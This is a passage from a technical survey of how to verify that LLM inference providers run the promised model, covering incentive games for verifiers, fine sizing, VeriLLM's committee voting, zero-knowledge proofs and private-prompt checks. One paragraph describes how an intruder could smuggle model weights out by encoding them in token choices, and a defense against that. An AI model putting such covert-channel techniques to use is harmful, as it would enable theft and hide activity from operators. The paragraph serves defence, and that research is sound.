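where L is the verifier's own loss if a false answer stands. The provider's deposit does not appear in this formula. For a fixed reward, a larger deposit leads the verifier to check less often and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. It helps only if the reward grows with it, as in EigenAI, which pays challengers a share of the fine.

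*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) analyzes a similar game in which the fine is 150 times the cost of running the model and the verifier's net reward is 100 times that cost. The provider then cheats on 0.99% of answers and the verifier checks 0.66% of all answers, so 0.98% of all answers are false and unchallenged. A customer who sends 50 requests a day would receive one such answer about every two days.

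### The impossibility theorem

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that if verifiers report only success or failure, no choice of rewards and fines creates a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the provider and the verifiers are all honest. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, each party follows a fixed plan, and none could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. The proof assumes that honest work always passes an honest check and that checking costs something.

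Suppose such an equilibrium exists. Because the provider is honest, a verifier that checks always reports success. If it reported success without checking, it would receive the same payment and save the cost of the check. It therefore has a reason to stop checking, which contradicts the assumption. Heavier fines for approving false answers don't change this, because an honest provider never gives the verifier a false answer to approve.

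The paper is about training, where verifiers repeat a few stages of a long run, but its proof uses nothing specific to training and applies equally to inference. It applies most exactly when reruns match bit for bit, because honest work then always passes. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states the same theorem for verification games in general, and cites analyses of Ethereum which found that its verifiers often have a financial incentive to skip their checks.

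A flat fee further weakens the incentive to check. In the training paper's version of the inequality, R is the reward for finding a cheat minus the payment for approving a good answer, so R falls as that payment rises. Verifiers may also do only part of the work. In one numerical example, they were supposed to check 50 stages, but checking 20 to 30 was enough to find most cheats, so they had little reason to check the rest.

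The theorem does not cover schemes in which verifiers report more than success or failure, and most of the proposed remedies use this opening.

### Planting errors

If providers make too few errors for checking to be profitable, the system can add some deliberately. Suppose 1% of the jobs that verifiers receive contain a deliberate error, and finding one earns R. Checking is then profitable if 0.01 · R is greater than its cost, c, even when every provider is honest. If a rerun costs 0.04 cents, R must exceed 4 cents. Payouts then average at least 0.04 cents per job, so customers pay for all the checking.

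Verifiers must not be able to recognize the planted errors without doing the full check. If the errors all came from a much smaller model, for example, a verifier could use a crude test that catches them but misses coarser rounding. Someone also has to create the errors, keep them secret and stop them from reaching customers. *It Takes Two* adds that someone has to judge the verifiers' reports, which means trusting an authority or holding a vote.

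The training scheme uses marks instead of harmful errors. To mark a stage, the provider runs it with one of two alternative seeds, which gives an equally valid result. The provider commits in advance to a list of the marked stages. A verifier earns a reward for naming the right seed and pays twice that amount for a wrong report. If a fifth of the stages are marked, checking takes 1.2 reruns per stage on average, because each marked stage needs a second rerun. The reward for each mark must therefore be more than six times the cost of a rerun. A similar method might work for sampled text, though not at temperature zero, where the seed has no effect.

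Planted marks give verifiers a reason to work, but the scheme still needs an honest majority, because five verifiers check each job and at least three have to agree. A provider can disguise a false stage as a marked one. An honest verifier tries one alternative seed and, if it fails, assumes the other, so it names the provider's seed half the time. With five honest verifiers, the chance of catching the false stage is 1/2. It falls to 5/16 if one of them colludes with the provider and to 1/8 if two do, and three colluding verifiers can approve anything.

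### Making verifiers show that they did the computation

Conway and colleagues propose an "attention challenge." The provider first publishes only a hash of its answer joined to its address. Each verifier computes the answer itself and hashes it with its own address. If this hash is below a set threshold, the verifier must respond before the provider reveals the answer or lose a sum G from its deposit. Only someone who knows the answer can tell whether a response is due.

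If the threshold selects a verifier with probability t, a verifier that skips the check loses tG on average, where G is its deposit. Checking is therefore worthwhile when tG exceeds c, the cost of checking, whatever the provider does. In the paper's example, c is 0.1 cents, t is 0.1% and G is $1. These values make tG equal to c, so the deposit would have to be slightly more than $1.

The challenge makes checking much more expensive. Because the answer is still hidden, verifiers have to generate it token by token and cannot use the faster prefill pass. They also need exactly the same text as the provider, or their hashes will be useless. And one verifier can compute the answer and pass it to the others. Including the address in the hash stops them from copying each other's responses, but they can still share the answer. (*VeriLLM* has verifiers commit to their hidden states before they learn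 which entries to open, which works with prefill.)

### Paying verifiers to agree

Another approach, peer prediction, pays each verifier according to how its report compares with the others', so nobody has to know the right answer. Suppose 10% of jobs contain planted errors, and two verifiers each earn 1 cent if their reports match and lose 10 cents if they differ. If the other verifier is honest, a verifier that always reports success earns on average 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 10 = −0.1 cents per job, while an honest one earns 1 cent minus the cost of checking.

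But if both verifiers always report success, they each earn 1 cent for no work. A verifier that started checking would then disagree with its lazy partner on every planted error and lose money. *It Takes Two* (Zhao et al.) proposes a more careful payment scheme under which a lazy verifier cannot expect a profit. This guarantee assumes that the other verifiers are honest, with some allowance for a dishonest minority. The scheme can therefore keep an honest group checking, but it does not guarantee that a lazy group will start.

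### Choosing the checks at random

In proof of sampling, the system rather than the verifiers chooses which answers to check. After a server returns an answer, the system sends the same prompt and seed, with probability p, to another randomly chosen server, which doesn't see the first answer. The second server earns the ordinary fee whether or not the first one cheated. If the hashes of the two answers differ, the other servers vote on which server was wrong.

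Let F be the fee, S the fine and c the cost of running the model. An honest server earns F − c. One that returns a made-up answer earns F if there is no second run and loses S if there is, or F − p(F + S) on average. Honesty therefore pays better if p(F + S) > c. Zhang and Wang also allow for a server that controls a share r of the network, which gives

p > c / ((1 − r)(F + S))

With a fee of 1.2c, a fine of 150c and r = 10%, the system has to repeat only 0.735% of requests.

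Zhang and Wang conclude that the only equilibrium is for every server to be honest. This depends on their assumption that two servers' answers match only if both are honest or they collude. But servers that independently substitute the same smaller model, with the same seed and exact arithmetic, would also produce matching answers. Once this substitution was common, a server that ran the full model would pay more for computation and earn the same fee. The system could discourage the substitution by sending some requests to a server it trusts, or by planting requests with known answers.

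### How large the fine must be

Random audits deter a provider only if the fine is large enough. Suppose an audit happens with probability p and recognizes a cheat with probability d. The provider is caught with probability pd and pays S. Otherwise it keeps its gain, g. Cheating loses money on average if

pdS > (1 − pd)g

Alves and colleagues use the same condition for EigenAI, with a single probability in place of pd. If p is 1%, d is 1 and the gain is one cent, the fine must exceed 99 cents. The fine must exceed the following amounts for other values:

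| Audit rate | Detection rate | Gain of one cent | Gain of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $9.99 | $999 million |
| 1% | 100% | 99 cents | $99 million |
| 10% | 100% | 9 cents | $9 million |
| 50% | 100% | 1 cent | $1 million |

The deposit has to be larger than one fine, because a provider can cheat many times before the first fine takes effect. If it cheats on all 100,000 requests it answers each day and settles its account once a day, a 1% audit finds about 1,000 cheats. At 99 cents each, the fines come to $990, which equals the gain on the other 99,000 answers. With a deposit of only 99 cents, the provider would keep nearly all of that gain.

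*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) identifies another weakness: many systems take only a fraction of the remaining deposit for each offense, so the fines shrink. Suppose the deposit is $5, the fraction is 20% and the audit rate is 1%. The first fine is $1, which at that audit rate is just enough to offset a gain of one cent per cheat. The next fines are 80 cents and 64 cents, but the gain per cheat stays the same, so cheating is profitable after the first fine.

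The extra deposit needed to prevent this depends on how long the provider expects to stay. Shang and colleagues calculate that it is 3.8% if the provider has about a 95% chance of continuing for another day. By the same formula, a provider with a 99.9% chance would need about three times the original deposit. They report that cheating could add 1.5% to 8% to honest income in three existing systems. These figures may be too high, since their formula gives only about 0.9% for a 1% audit rate, 20% fines, a 95% chance of continuing and a saving of a quarter of the fee. Making providers restore their deposits after each fine would be a simple solution. Shang and colleagues instead propose auditing suspicious providers more often, taking a larger share from repeat offenders, and holding deposits for a time after a provider leaves.

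### Fines for honest providers

Taking the whole deposit after the first offense would also work, and in Shang and colleagues' simulations it made every cheating strategy they tried unprofitable. But an honest provider would then lose its whole deposit over a single false alarm. EigenAI's bit-exact reruns make this less likely but still possible, because a faulty memory chip can make an honest provider's answer fail to match.

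False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a provider that expects fines anyway has less to lose by cheating. If an audit wrongly flags honest work with probability f, the condition becomes

p(d − f)S > (1 − pd)g

*VeriLLM*'s test flags honest work 1.9% of the time. If 1% of responses are audited, an audit catches a subtle cheat 10% of the time, and cheating gains one cent per response, the fine must exceed $12.33 to deter the cheat, compared with $9.99 if there were no false alarms. An honest provider would then lose about 0.23 cents per response on average. If the test flags honest work as often as it flags the cheat, no fine can deter cheating. Repeating the test before imposing a fine helps if the errors are independent.

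### Collusion and gains from outside

The source of a verifier's reward can create new reasons to cheat. Alves and colleagues' scheme uses the provider's fine to pay both the challenger and the verifiers who vote on the dispute. The voters therefore profit from convicting an honest provider, and the scheme relies solely on the assumption that honest parties hold two thirds of the deposits to rule this out. A dishonest provider could also use a second identity to challenge itself. If challengers receive half the fine, the provider gets that half back, so the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

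A provider can also bribe verifiers to stay silent. This is harder if the provider doesn't know who will check, or if anyone can object. Shang and colleagues address collusion among challengers by requiring a group with at least one honest member, but that is the assumption the payments were supposed to justify.

Most of these calculations count only the fee and the saved computation as what a provider gains by cheating. A false answer can be worth far more to someone outside the system. EigenAI's suggested uses include judging prediction markets, where a single ruling could decide a $1 million bet. At a 1% audit rate, the fine would have to exceed $99 million to deter cheating. Zhao and colleagues note that an unlimited fine would deter everyone but would need an unlimited deposit, and they leave providers with outside motives largely to future work. It makes more sense to check every such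 answer before anybody acts on it.

### When the user checks a proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need to pay a third party for checking. As Akbari Nodehi and colleagues point out, its soundness does not depend on how the other participants behave. A provider that would gain $1 million by cheating is no more likely to succeed with each attempt at forgery than one that would gain a cent. It can afford more attempts, but Sable's soundness error is so small that even an enormous number of them would be unlikely to succeed.

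A weaker form of the dilemma remains, because verifying a proof takes time and customers can skip it. If a provider learned that its customers never ran the verifier, it could send them worthless files instead of proofs. A customer can prevent this by having software check each proof before releasing the payment.

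## Does VeriLLM need one honest verifier or an honest majority?

In September 2025, VeriLLM claimed to be secure if at least one verifier assigned to each job is honest. In January 2026, it claimed security under a global honest majority, meaning that more than half of all registered verifiers are honest. The two claims differ in practice because a small committee checks each job, and a committee drawn from a mostly honest pool can still be mostly dishonest.

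VeriLLM is meant for networks that strangers can join with their own hardware, so it has to tolerate rounding differences as well as dishonesty. Most of its designers work for Gradient, a company in Singapore that builds software for pooling other people's computers. Gradient (2025) describes one such program, Parallax, as joining laptops, desktops and GPUs that people already own into a network that behaves like a single fast machine.

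### How VeriLLM checks a job

In the September design, each machine registers for one slice of the model's layers and pays a deposit. A coordinating program, the scheduler, then handles each request as follows:

1. The scheduler draws one provider and several verifiers for each slice. It uses a verifiable random function, which turns a secret key and the request into a random-looking number, along with a proof that the number is correct. Anyone can check the proof, so the scheduler can't simply pick its friends.
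2. The providers generate the answer. For every token, each one builds a Merkle tree over the hidden state leaving its slice and signs the root. The scheduler adds its own signature and stores the hidden state.
3. The scheduler sends each verifier the stored hidden states that entered its slice. The verifier runs the slice over the whole sequence in one prefill pass.
4. Before seeing the provider's output, the verifier publishes a Merkle root of its own hidden state for the last token on a blockchain.
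5. The scheduler sends the provider's output. The verifier compares the two, decides whether to accept, and publishes a hash of its verdict and a random number, so that nobody can copy the verdict.
6. A second random draw selects entries from the last token's hidden state. The verifiers reveal their verdicts and open those entries, and a smart contract compares them with the provider's.
7. The contract counts the verdicts. If at least half of the verifiers accept, the answer stands. If most reject it and their values agree with one another, the provider loses its deposit. Verifiers whose openings fail the checks are also fined.
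8. A provider that loses can ask for one re-verification by a larger committee. If that committee accepts the answer, the contract cancels the fine and instead fines the verifiers who voted to reject. If it also rejects the answer, the provider pays for the second round.

A committee checks every job, so nobody has to wait days for a possible objection. VeriLLM simulates 8-bit rounding, early stopping, forged answers and lazy verifiers on ten machines, and reports detection rates above 99.8% for all four, with a final ruling in one to three seconds.

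VeriLLM's 1% figure for the cost of verification leaves out blockchain fees, which its designers put at about 0.4 cents per verification. Their test request took 1,278 milliseconds of inference, which would cost about 0.09 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour, so the fees are more than four times the cost of producing the answer.

### What the smart contract can judge

VeriLLM's contract checks signatures, Merkle openings and the random draw, then tests whether the verifiers' values are close to the provider's. It never runs any part of the model, so a provider and three of five verifiers can submit the same false values, pass these checks and outvote the two honest verifiers. opML's contract avoids this weakness by executing the disputed step itself.

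The contract also receives only the last token's hidden state. The verifiers compare the whole sequence on their own machines, but if they disagree about a token in the middle of the answer, the contract must rely on their votes alone. The verifiers of the final slice also check that the last token matches the model's own choice. But that token is usually the end marker, and a smaller model's answer would often pass this check because the full model would also stop there.

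One formula in the September paper would fine honest verifiers for catching a cheating provider. It fines any verifier with a sampled value too far from the provider's, and an honest verifier's values will be far from a cheating provider's. The voting rule in step 7 contradicts this formula by rewarding verifiers who reject an answer and agree with each other. An implementation would have to follow the voting rule.

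The sampled openings are meant to stop verifiers from approving without checking. They show that a verifier had the right values when it committed, but not that it computed them. The output of one slice is the input of the next, so the machines assigned to the next slice receive the very values that a lazy verifier needs. Suppose an operator owns 10% of the machines for every slice, and each slice gets one provider and five verifiers. If one of its machines has to verify a slice, there is a 47% chance that it also has a machine among the six working on the next one:

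1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

That machine can pass the values to the verifier, which can add a little noise and commit to them without running the model. A provider could also give its values directly to a colluding verifier. The scheduler could discourage copying by sending some verifiers altered inputs, for which the provider's values would be wrong.

VeriLLM's other defense against laziness is to make checking look like ordinary work. Inference and verification use the same message formats, and the two jobs are indistinguishable to a machine at the start of prefill. This protection ends when the answer begins, because a provider then receives one new token at a time, while a verifier receives the complete sequence at once and never decodes.

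### Where the one-honest-verifier claim came from

The September paper supports its claim with the probability that a committee has no honest member. If f of n registered verifiers are dishonest and the scheduler draws k of them, this is

C(f, k) / C(n, k) ≈ (f/n)ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k verifiers from n. With 30% dishonest and a committee of ten, the result is about six in a million. This would be the right calculation if a single honest verifier could overturn a false answer. In a vote, dishonest verifiers need only half the committee. The chance that at least five of the ten are dishonest is 15%, about 25,000 times greater.

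In the September design, a verifier that finds an error can give the contract a zero-knowledge proof that part of the provider's record is inconsistent with the model's computation. The contract checks the proof and fines the provider, regardless of how the other verifiers voted. This is the only part of the design that lets one honest verifier overrule a dishonest majority. Random selection only makes it likely that an honest verifier is on the committee, and commitments only stop the provider from changing its record.

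The September paper is inconsistent about when a verifier may submit a proof. Its voting rules mention the proof only for an indeterminate result, in which the verifiers neither accept the answer nor agree on why it is wrong. Under those rules, if a dishonest majority accepts a false answer, that decision is final. But the security analysis allows any honest verifier to submit a proof, and the appendix calls for one whenever the provider or a verifier disputes the result. The claim that one honest verifier is enough holds only under this broader rule.

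VeriLLM also reports no proving times or proof sizes for disputes, and it lists the integration of zero-knowledge proof systems as future work. The language model proofs it cites include zkGPT, which needed 21.8 seconds for one pass of GPT-2. VeriLLM's own tests used Qwen2.5-7B, which is about 60 times as large. Faster systems such as Sable have since made it more realistic to settle disputes with proofs, but Sable proves an exact integer computation, while VeriLLM's providers use floating point. A proof that showed only a difference from an exact run could therefore wrongly implicate an honest provider, so the proof would have to show that the error exceeds the tolerance. This is closer to what FlashProve-Next does for sampled blocks.

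Cost would also be a problem if disputes were common. The appendix considers a committee of six verifiers, each with an 80% chance of being honest, and gives an honest run a 99% chance of landing close enough to the true result. If at least four reports agree, the committee reaches a decision. Otherwise, the case goes to a proof. With these numbers, fewer than four reports are correct in about 11% of jobs. If all those jobs needed proofs with Sable's overhead of 69 on a busy server, this would add about 7.5 times the cost of inference, averaged over all jobs. Dishonest verifiers could demand even more proofs, since 74% of such committees have at least one dishonest member. A deposit that the losing side forfeits would make this expensive for them.

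The current abstract claims "security with incentive guarantees" and doesn't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that, without a working proof for disputes, the final decision depends on a vote, which requires an honest majority among the voters.

### The odds for a committee

Suppose 30% of a large pool is dishonest and the scheduler draws five verifiers at random. The chance that exactly three are dishonest is 10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² = 13.2%, and the chances for four and five are 2.8% and 0.24%. The honest-majority assumption therefore fails for 16.3% of committees, or about one in six. The assumption of at least one honest verifier fails only when all five are dishonest, which happens in about one committee in 410. The honest-majority assumption thus fails about 67 times as often.

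An even number of verifiers makes the vote less safe, because under the September rules an answer passes when exactly half approve it. With six verifiers instead of five, the chance that dishonest verifiers can approve a false answer rises from 16.3% to 25.6%. Requiring four matching reports, the threshold in the appendix, reduces that chance to 7%.

These figures are for one slice. A model divided into four slices has four providers and four committees, and corrupting any one slice can change the answer. If providers come from the same pool as verifiers, each has a 30% chance of being dishonest. The chance that a slice has both a dishonest provider and a dishonest majority among its five verifiers is then 0.3 · 0.163 = 4.9%, and the chance that at least one of the four slices does is 18%. If one honest verifier per committee were enough to stop a dishonest provider, the chance that at least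 one slice could be corrupted would be about 0.3%.

Larger committees make dishonest majorities rarer, but each verifier adds another rerun. The last column of this table uses the 37% cost per rerun calculated earlier for SGLang with 32 requests at once:

| Committee size | Dishonest majority if 30% of the pool is dishonest | Dishonest majority if 45% is dishonest | Cost of all reruns, relative to inference |
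|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 41% | 1.9 times |
| 15 | 5.0% | 35% | 5.6 times |
| 25 | 1.7% | 31% | 9.3 times |
| 51 | 0.14% | 24% | 19 times |
| 101 | 0.001% | 16% | 37 times |

A narrow honest majority across the whole pool is therefore a weak guarantee. If 55% of the pool is honest, even a committee of 101 has a dishonest majority about one time in six. That committee's reruns would also cost more than half as much as a Sable proof, which customers can check with their own program without trusting any other verifier.

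The honest majority has to hold in every group that serves a customer's request, not only across the "global" pool, because the scheduler draws each committee from the machines registered for one slice of one model. Operators choose where to register, so an attacker can concentrate its machines in one group. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines in 20 groups of 50. An attacker with 30 machines, all in one group, would control 3% of the network but 60% of that group, and would have a majority on about 69% of the group's five-member committees.

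Publicly checkable randomness doesn't entirely prevent favorable draws either. In the September design, the committee depends on the request, the slice and the size of the group, and the scheduler can use its secret key to compute the result in advance. A scheduler working with a dishonest customer could keep changing a space or a comma in the prompt until the draw suited them. If 30% of the pool were dishonest, finding a committee of five with a dishonest majority would take about six attempts on average. This is a threat when the customer wants a false ruling that other people will rely on, for instance to settle a bet, but not when the customer wants a correct answer. A random number fixed after the request, from a source that neither the scheduler nor the customer controls, would prevent it.

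### Lemma E.1: why 51% honest may not be enough

Honest verifiers can also vote the wrong way because of rounding differences. Suppose 51 of 100 verifiers are honest, and each honest verifier has a 5% chance of missing the tolerance. On average, only about 48.5 of them report correctly, which is less than a majority. By Lemma E.1, the honest share of the pool must exceed about 55% at this error rate.

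A simple calculation gives about the same figure. Let h be the honest share. If a correct vote requires only the verifier's own run to stay within the tolerance, then 0.95h must exceed one half, and h must be above 52.6%. If the run it is compared with must stay within the tolerance too, the condition is

0.95² · h > 0.5

which gives h > 55.4%.

This threshold only ensures that correct votes outnumber false ones on average over a very large pool. At an honest share of 55%, with 5% of honest votes lost, a committee of five would have a correct majority just 54% of the time, and a committee of 101 about 67% of the time.

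The calculation also treats honest mistakes as independent, which they may not be, because all the verifiers compare their results with the same provider's run. If that provider uses an unusual chip, several honest verifiers could reject its answer for the same reason, and adding more verifiers with similar hardware would not help. The tolerance therefore has to work for every kind of machine in the pool.

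### Telling hardware differences from coarser weights

The VeriLLM paper compares hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. It also compares a version with compressed weights, run on the RTX 5090, against the full model on the M4. The test sorts each pair of values by whether their exponents match and how far apart their mantissas are.

When exponents differ, the mantissas in an honest run should usually differ by a large amount, because honest exponent mismatches mostly occur near powers of two. For example, 1.99 is 1.99 · 2⁰ and 2.01 is 1.005 · 2¹. The two numbers are almost equal, but the exponent rises by one and the mantissa drops from nearly its highest value to nearly its lowest.

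These percentages come from the published counts, with the limits the designers chose for the verifiers' own comparison and the looser ones for the blockchain:

| | Differing exponents | Small differences among matching exponents | Large mantissa differences among differing exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, 3,584 values | 3.2% | 81% | 78% |
| Honest run, 64 values | 4.7% | 79% | 67% |
| Compressed weights, 3,584 values | 16.6% | 24% | 58% |
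| Limit for verifiers | below 5% | above 80% | above 75% |
| Limit on the blockchain | below 8% | above 75% | above 70% |

With 3,584 values, the honest run and the compressed weights differ greatly, most clearly in the middle column (81% against 24%). This is good evidence that the test can recognize such compression despite the change from Apple to NVIDIA hardware. However, the honest run clears the verifiers' limit in that column by less than one percentage point, so an honest run on another pair of devices could easily fail.

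The honest sample of 64 values fails even the looser blockchain test. Only three exponents differed, and two of the three mantissa differences were large, which is 67% when the rule requires more than 70%. With so few mismatches, a single value decides the result. Opening each value on a blockchain costs money, which favors a small random sample, but this part of the test needs either hundreds of values or a rule that skips it when there are few mismatches.

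The experiment also covers only one model and one pair of devices, and 3,584 is the length of a single hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B. The designers also report over 99.9% detection of 8-bit rounding, but these counts cover only the compressed version, which rounds more coarsely. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, so the 8-bit result would be more convincing with counts from many prompts and GPU types. In another test, VeriLLM's chosen thresholds flagged 1.9% of honest runs. If each honest vote had the same chance of being lost, the honest share would have to exceed about 51%.

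### Does the threat of a second vote keep verifiers honest?

The argument that VeriLLM's verifiers will be honest depends on their expecting to lose money if they lie or skip the work. The September paper calls skipping a "strictly dominated strategy," meaning that a verifier who skips the work does worse no matter what the other verifiers do.

The appendix supports a more limited conclusion. With its committee of six, an honest verifier's report is accepted at least 92.6% of the time and a guess at most 12.5%. Suppose each accepted report earns R, each rejected one costs a fine S, and the check costs c. Doing the work is then better than guessing if

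(0.926 − 0.125) · (R + S) > c

so the reward and fine together need only exceed about 1.25 times the cost of a check. That is easy to arrange. But the calculation assumes that the other verifiers are honest 80% of the time and that a verifier who skips the work can only guess. If it can get the provider's values from the next slice, it will pass whenever the provider is honest, and it saves c. Honest work can be a verifier's best choice when most others are honest and copying is impossible, but it isn't best in every case.

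Re-verification is meant to protect the system when the first committee has a dishonest majority. It works fairly well for honest providers. With 30% of the pool dishonest, a first committee of five could convict an honest provider 16.3% of the time. If the provider appeals to a separately drawn committee of 15, that committee has a 5% chance of also having a dishonest majority, which reduces wrongful convictions to about 0.8%. Verifiers who lie to convict a provider can therefore expect to be fined.

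The same rule doesn't catch false answers that the first committee accepts, because only a provider that has lost the first vote can ask for a second. A dishonest provider's accomplices on the committee therefore run no risk from re-verification. For such a provider, the chance of a dishonest majority stays at 16.3%, however honest the larger committee would have been.

The fines also favor acceptance, so a cautious verifier might accept doubtful answers. A verifier that correctly rejects an answer may lose its deposit if the provider appeals and a dishonest second committee reverses the verdict, while one that wrongly accepts faces no appeal. If the fine is 100 times the cost of a check and the chance of reversal is 5%, an honest verifier's expected loss from each appeal is the cost of five checks.

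Guilty providers may find appeals worthwhile too. With 15 verifiers, the second round costs about 5.6 times as much as the inference. A guilty provider has a 5% chance of avoiding its fine and a 95% chance of having to pay for the round as well as the fine, so on average it gains by appealing if the fine is more than about 105 times the cost of inference. In Zhang and Wang's model of proof of sampling, the fine is 150 times that cost. Charging more for a failed appeal would discourage guilty providers and add little to an honest provider's expected costs, since an honest provider would usually win.

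Allowing any member of the first committee to appeal would correct the main imbalance. A false answer would then survive only if all five members were dishonest or if the second committee also had a dishonest majority. With the same pool and committee sizes, this would happen about 1% of the time instead of 16.3%. One honest verifier could trigger the second vote, but rejecting the false answer would still require an honest majority on the larger committee.

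The second committee would also need its own reason to be honest. There is only one round of re-verification, so no later vote can fine its members for a false verdict. If they expect one another to check carefully, a member that copies the provider or lies takes a risk, because its report would stand out. If they expect one another to approve the answer, a member that rejects it will be in the minority and may forfeit its reward. Assuming a global honest majority rules out the second outcome, because most verifiers are then honest whatever they are paid. The incentives can then discourage a selfish minority, but the majority's honesty is still an assumption.

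## What can be checked when the weights are secret or the parties are rivals?

VeriLLM and opML rely on outside verifiers, who need the model's weights to rerun it. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies that sell access to secret models will not give the weights to strangers, and rival states are even less likely to give them to each other.

### Who can rerun a secret model

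Song notes that a customer of a closed service never has everything needed for a rerun. The provider therefore has to give access to a verifier it trusts, such as an auditing firm or a government institute. If that verifier reruns real requests, it also sees customers' prompts.

Relying on at least one verifier to be honest is much riskier when only a few parties can check. If each has an independent 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 75% with two verifiers and 99.9% with ten. When the provider admits only two auditors, their honesty may not be independent, because the provider chooses both and sets the terms of their access. A customer who doubts them can't repeat the check.

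A provider can also rerun its own answers to catch an intruder who has taken over the machines that serve customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes doing this on an isolated server. Where several next words are plausible, the intruder could encode pieces of the weights in the choice of word, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. Checking the tokens against a fixed seed leaves the intruder few such choices. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the output's information usable for smuggling, which would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The check protects the provider but gives customers no independent evidence, because the provider controls both servers.

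### What zero-knowledge proofs change

With zero-knowledge proofs, no auditor needs access to the weights. But customers can't recompute a commitment from secret weights, so a series of valid proofs shows only that the provider used the same committed weights each time.

An outside evaluator could demand proofs while testing the model and publish the commitment with its results. Customers who later check proofs against the same commitment would know they were using the model the evaluator tested, though neither they nor the evaluator had seen its weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version of a model is running as both commercially useful and feasible with current methods.

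Song's definition of zero knowledge still allows outsiders to learn the number of hidden reasoning tokens and cache hits, the dates of model updates, and upper bounds on the model's size. Song has also postponed hiding the type of architecture.

### Hiding a test in a private prompt

Some customers instead want to keep the prompt secret from a provider that runs an open model they can't run themselves. Two existing techniques can hide the prompt. With fully homomorphic encryption, the provider computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With secure multi-party computation, the customer splits each number into random-looking shares, for example 5 into 37 and −32, and sends them to separate servers that compute the answer together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the provider with a test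 hidden in the input, since a provider that can't read its input can't recognize the test.

In their simpler protocol, the customer inserts three tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the prompt. The attention mask keeps the sentinels and the real tokens from influencing each other. The customer picks the sentinels from a public list for which a trusted party has already computed the model's scores, then compares those scores with the ones the provider returns.

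In honest runs that differed only in batch size, the absolute differences between the scores added up to at most 11. The total was at least 471 after one step of fine-tuning and at least 3,499 after rounding to 8 bits, so Pal and colleagues recommend a limit of 15 to 20. Honest runs on other hardware might produce larger differences.

This protocol has a serious weakness when used with secure multi-party computation, which leaves token positions visible. A provider can skip some positions and hope that none of them holds a sentinel. With 128 real tokens and three sentinels, a provider that skips one position passes the check 98% of the time, and one that skips half the positions passes about one time in eight.

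The second protocol therefore tests every position. The customer adds one of 100 possible noise patterns to the tokens' vectors before sending them, and a small trained program tries to recognize the pattern in the hidden states that come back. It succeeds about 99% of the time. But the customer accepts only if every position matches. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts:

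1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.72

Allowing a few mismatches would fix this but would also let the provider skip a few positions. Pal and colleagues got the best results by adding the same pattern to every token, but a provider that skipped a position might then be able to copy the encrypted hidden state from another position, which would contain the right pattern.

On an A100, the second protocol took 2,260 seconds (38 minutes) to generate 100 tokens with Llama-2-7B, and the customer's check took 18 seconds. Pal and colleagues report that this is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, which took 35,860 seconds. In that comparison, zkLLM proves a separate pass for each new token, but a single pass over the finished text could cover all 100. zkLLM took 370 seconds to prove one pass over the prompt, so used this way it would probably be faster than the new protocol. Sable and FlashProve are faster still. The new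 protocol's advantage is that it hides the prompt, which these proofs do not.

Its security depends on an honestly computed list of scores, an honestly trained noise program, and at least one server that does not collude. If all the servers combine their shares, they can read the prompt and find the sentinels.

### Maverick: checking each multiplication

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) needs only one server and is fast enough for ordinary use. The server multiplies by the weight matrices, which is most of the computation, and the customer's computer does everything else, including attention. The system is unrelated to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, although the researchers tested it on that model.

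The customer needs a quick way to check that a matrix M times a vector x equals the server's answer y. Freivalds' check saves no work on a single vector. A customer who recomputed a few random entries of y would probably miss a single wrong one, so Maverick first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads each error over many entries.

Suppose M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6), so the correct answer is (17, 39). A simple code turns two numbers a and b into four: a, b, a + b and a + 2b. Applied to the rows of M, it gives

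(1, 2), (3, 4), (4, 6), (7, 10)

Anyone can compute this list in advance, because it doesn't depend on x. If the server returns (17, 40), the customer encodes it as 17, 40, 57 and 97. Multiplying x by the four encoded rows gives 17, 39, 56 and 95. Three of the four values differ, so checking one random row catches the error with 75% probability, compared with 50% without the code.

In general, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most

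[(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1 / (|F| − 1)]ˡ

where δ is the smallest share of encoded values that an error can change, t is the number of encoded rows the customer combines, |F| is the number of values in the arithmetic, and l is the number of repetitions. In the benchmark of this check, δ is one half, t is 31, |F| is about 2 billion and l is 2, so the bound is about one in 10¹⁸. Unlike Sable's soundness, it doesn't depend on the strength of a hash function. Even a server with unlimited computing power can't do better, as long as it doesn't know which rows the customer has picked.

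In the verification-only mode, the server reads the prompt, runs the whole model and sends the customer the result of every multiplication. The customer's computer repeats the steps between multiplications, which take little computation, to get the input to each multiplication and check its result. It must repeat these steps exactly, so Merbaum and colleagues built them from basic operations that every standard chip rounds the same way.

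A laptop without a separate GPU produced checked output from Qwen3-32B at about eight tokens per second, whereas running the model on the laptop itself took almost an hour for 128 tokens. With Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, the rate was 7 to 15 tokens per second. The server does no extra computation, and perplexity changes by at most 0.2%. Sable's 8.3% loss of accuracy is larger partly because its whole model runs in integers, while Maverick returns to floating point after each multiplication.

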